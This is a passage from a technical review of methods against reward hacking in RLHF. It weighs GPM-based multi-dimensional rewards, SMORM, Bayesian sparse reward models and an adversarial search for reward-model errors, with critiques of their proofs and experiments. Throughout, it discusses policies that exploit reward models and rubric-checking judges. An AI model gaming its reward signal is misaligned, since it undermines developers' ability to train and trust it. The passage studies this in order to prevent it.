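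The controller also reweights the dimensions and can raise the KL penalty to 20 times its original strength. Umer and colleagues don't test these two changes separately, and developers could strengthen the KL penalty during training with a scalar reward too.

### Would several scalar rewards work as well?

Umer and colleagues argue mathematically that GPRL resists exploitation. An answer that beats another on one dimension but loses on all the others gets the lower total advantage if its weighted losses exceed its weighted gain. Under scalar rewards, they say, such an answer always wins.

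The first part is true of any weighted sum. The proof uses neither the GPM's vectors nor the fact that swapping two answers flips the sign of a score. If the three columns in the earlier example came from three scalar reward models, the advantages would be the same. The drift measure would also work with those models, since it needs only several numbers for each answer.

The contrast with scalar rewards depends on the extra assumption that the scalar model already gives the exploiting answer the higher score. If it does, GRPO will favour that answer. But a good scalar model might score the balanced answer higher, and a bad GPM might fail the condition about losses and gains.

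The obvious baseline is a policy trained on several scalar rewards, each rescaled separately, with the same controller. Umer and colleagues do not include it in their main results or appendices. Their experiments therefore support using several rewards, but do not show that those rewards have to come from a GPM.

A GPM has a practical advantage because it can learn several dimensions from ordinary preference labels. A Bradley–Terry model that adds three outputs together could not do this, since only their sum would affect the loss. Developers would need separate labels for qualities such as correctness and verbosity to keep the outputs distinct.

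However, the GPM's dimensions are not uniquely determined either. All the weights are 1 in these experiments, so rotating the dimensions into one another would change the separate averages, and therefore the advantages, without changing any preference. Two GPMs that agree on every comparison could train a policy differently, and minimising the preference loss does not select the more useful set of dimensions.

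The comparison with Bradley–Terry also used only one starting policy, one reward dataset and one set of training prompts, and all its judges were AI models. Umer and colleagues applied GPRL to three other starting policies, but without matching scalar runs. On Gemma 2 9B, GPRL reached 74.31%. SimPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, had reached 72.4% on the same model, using labels from ArmoRM, which combines scores for several qualities into one. The training setups differ, but the 1.9-point gap suggests that GPRL's lead over scalar methods may not always be as large as 14.6 points.

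None of these policies trained against a judge that writes out its reasoning. Such judges can be exploited too, since policies have learned to exploit language models that check answers against rubrics. A fair test would train a scalar model, a GPM and a generative judge from the same base model on the same preferences, then train the same policy against each. People, or a judge from an unrelated model family, would compare the policies' answers at several points in training. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would keep a reward model from looking safe merely because its policy had learned more slowly.

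### Remedies that keep a scalar reward

A reward model can learn from several qualities and still output a single number during policy training. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose a model called SMORM. It has one shared language model with two output layers. One layer gives an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward $r$, and the other, $R$, predicts ratings for several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

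$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\;+\;\big\|R(x',y')-\text{ratings}\big\|^2.$$

The ratings can come from different prompts and answers than the preferences. The second loss pushes the shared model to represent distinctions that a choice between two answers might not reveal.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the Skywork preferences, and for SMORM they also used attribute ratings from HelpSteer2. They used prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback, to train policies and to choose the best of up to 405 sampled answers. The gold model was a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Unified-Feedback.

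Several earlier remedies failed at least one of these tests. A reward model that separates length from quality raised the gold score modestly when choosing among samples, but the score fell during policy training, so length was not the only weakness. A reward model that also keeps learning to generate text raised the gold score during policy training, but the score fell when choosing among more samples. Averaging a Bradley–Terry model with a separately trained attribute model helped in policy training but did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone when choosing among samples, because the attribute model had learned from much less data and was too weak.

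SMORM beat all of these in both tests. Its Bradley–Terry output worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Used alone, that output makes SMORM an ordinary scalar model that differs only in its training. This is evidence against Umer and colleagues' view that a scalar is the wrong form for the reward, though neither paper compares the two methods.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that an answer's average attribute score $r_m$ is at least $c\,r-\varepsilon$, where $r$ is its Bradley–Terry reward and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. They take this to mean that a high reward guarantees reasonable quality on the attributes. But the proof assumes that the model's internal representations are bounded. This also bounds both scores, so some $\varepsilon$ always makes the inequality true. Unless $\varepsilon$ is small, the inequality guarantees almost nothing about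 the attributes, so the case for SMORM depends on the experiments. These have a weakness too, because the gold judge is another reward model and may share some of SMORM's errors.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change how a scalar model computes its score. Their model represents each answer by a list $\theta$ of hidden factors and multiplies these by a list of shared weights $\Phi$:

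$$r(x,y)=\theta^{\top}\Phi.$$

All the numbers in both lists are zero or positive, and training pushes most of them towards zero, so an answer's reward comes from a few active factors. The model learns a probability distribution for each number instead of a single value, so it can represent uncertainty about an answer's factors and about how much each factor should count. The Bradley–Terry formula still converts rewards into preference probabilities.

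Pushing weights towards zero should make the model rely less on weak, accidental patterns in the data. Duan and colleagues report that this substantially reduces overoptimisation and makes the model more robust on unfamiliar data. It is less clear why it should remove a strong but misleading pattern. If annotators usually choose longer answers, a length factor predicts their choices well, and pushing weights towards zero does not distinguish it from a factor that tracks quality.

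### Searching for errors before training a policy

Developers can also look for a reward model's errors in advance and collect human labels to correct them. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, from October 2026, trains two language models to do this search. It starts with five small GPMs, each trained on about 10,000 comparisons from different prompts. An AI judge supplies the labels and stands in for human preferences.

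The search looks for comparisons on which the five GPMs disagree, since their average verdict is less reliable there. The average verdict matched the AI judge 92.0% of the time in the tenth of test comparisons with the least disagreement, but only 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the most.

The first language model, the Leader, writes an answer. The second, the Follower, reads that answer and writes another. Their objective is

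$$\min_{\text{Leader}}\;\max_{\text{Follower}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(P_1(y\succ y'\mid x),\dots,P_5(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the $i$-th GPM's preference probability, $y$ is the Leader's answer and $y'$ is the Follower's. The Leader tries to write answers that the GPMs judge consistently, while the Follower looks for alternatives that divide them. KL penalties keep both close to their starting models. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, because one player moves first and the other responds.

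Rewarding the Follower for variance gives it no reason to copy the Leader's answer. Every GPM assigns exactly 50% to a pair of identical answers, so copying produces no variance. If the reward were instead for bringing the average probability close to 50%, the Follower could earn it by copying.

Training made disagreement much more common, but it didn't make errors more common. The threshold for high disagreement is the level that 10% of the untrained models' pairs reach:

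| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with high disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs with high disagreement and a wrong verdict | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| All pairs with a wrong verdict | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The paper emphasises the second row, where the trained models found about twice as many errors for the same number of generated pairs. But the verdict was wrong in about 44% of the untrained models' high-disagreement pairs (4.4 out of 10.0), compared with 29.7% of the trained models'. Human labels usually cost much more than generated answers, so a developer with a fixed labelling budget might find more errors by generating more pairs from the untrained models and labelling those with the most disagreement.

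The search also misses errors that all five GPMs share. Even in the 10% of comparisons with the least disagreement, 8% of the verdicts were wrong. These errors could be especially harmful, because averaging several reward models does not protect against them.

Training optimizes a policy for high rewards, not for disagreement, so the errors that matter most are those that overrate an answer. One version of the game comes closer to such training by also rewarding the Follower when a chosen GPM prefers its answer to the Leader's. This version produced high-disagreement pairs about as often as the original.

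The Leader was a reasonable policy in its own right. In 54.9% of comparisons, the AI judge preferred its answers to those of a policy trained by Nash learning against one of the five GPMs. However, the Leader could write up to 1,500 tokens per answer in training and the other policy only 512, which may have affected the result.

The experiments do not show whether the search is worthwhile. Nobody has yet retrained these GPMs on the errors it found, so it is unknown whether retraining would make them harder for a policy to exploit.
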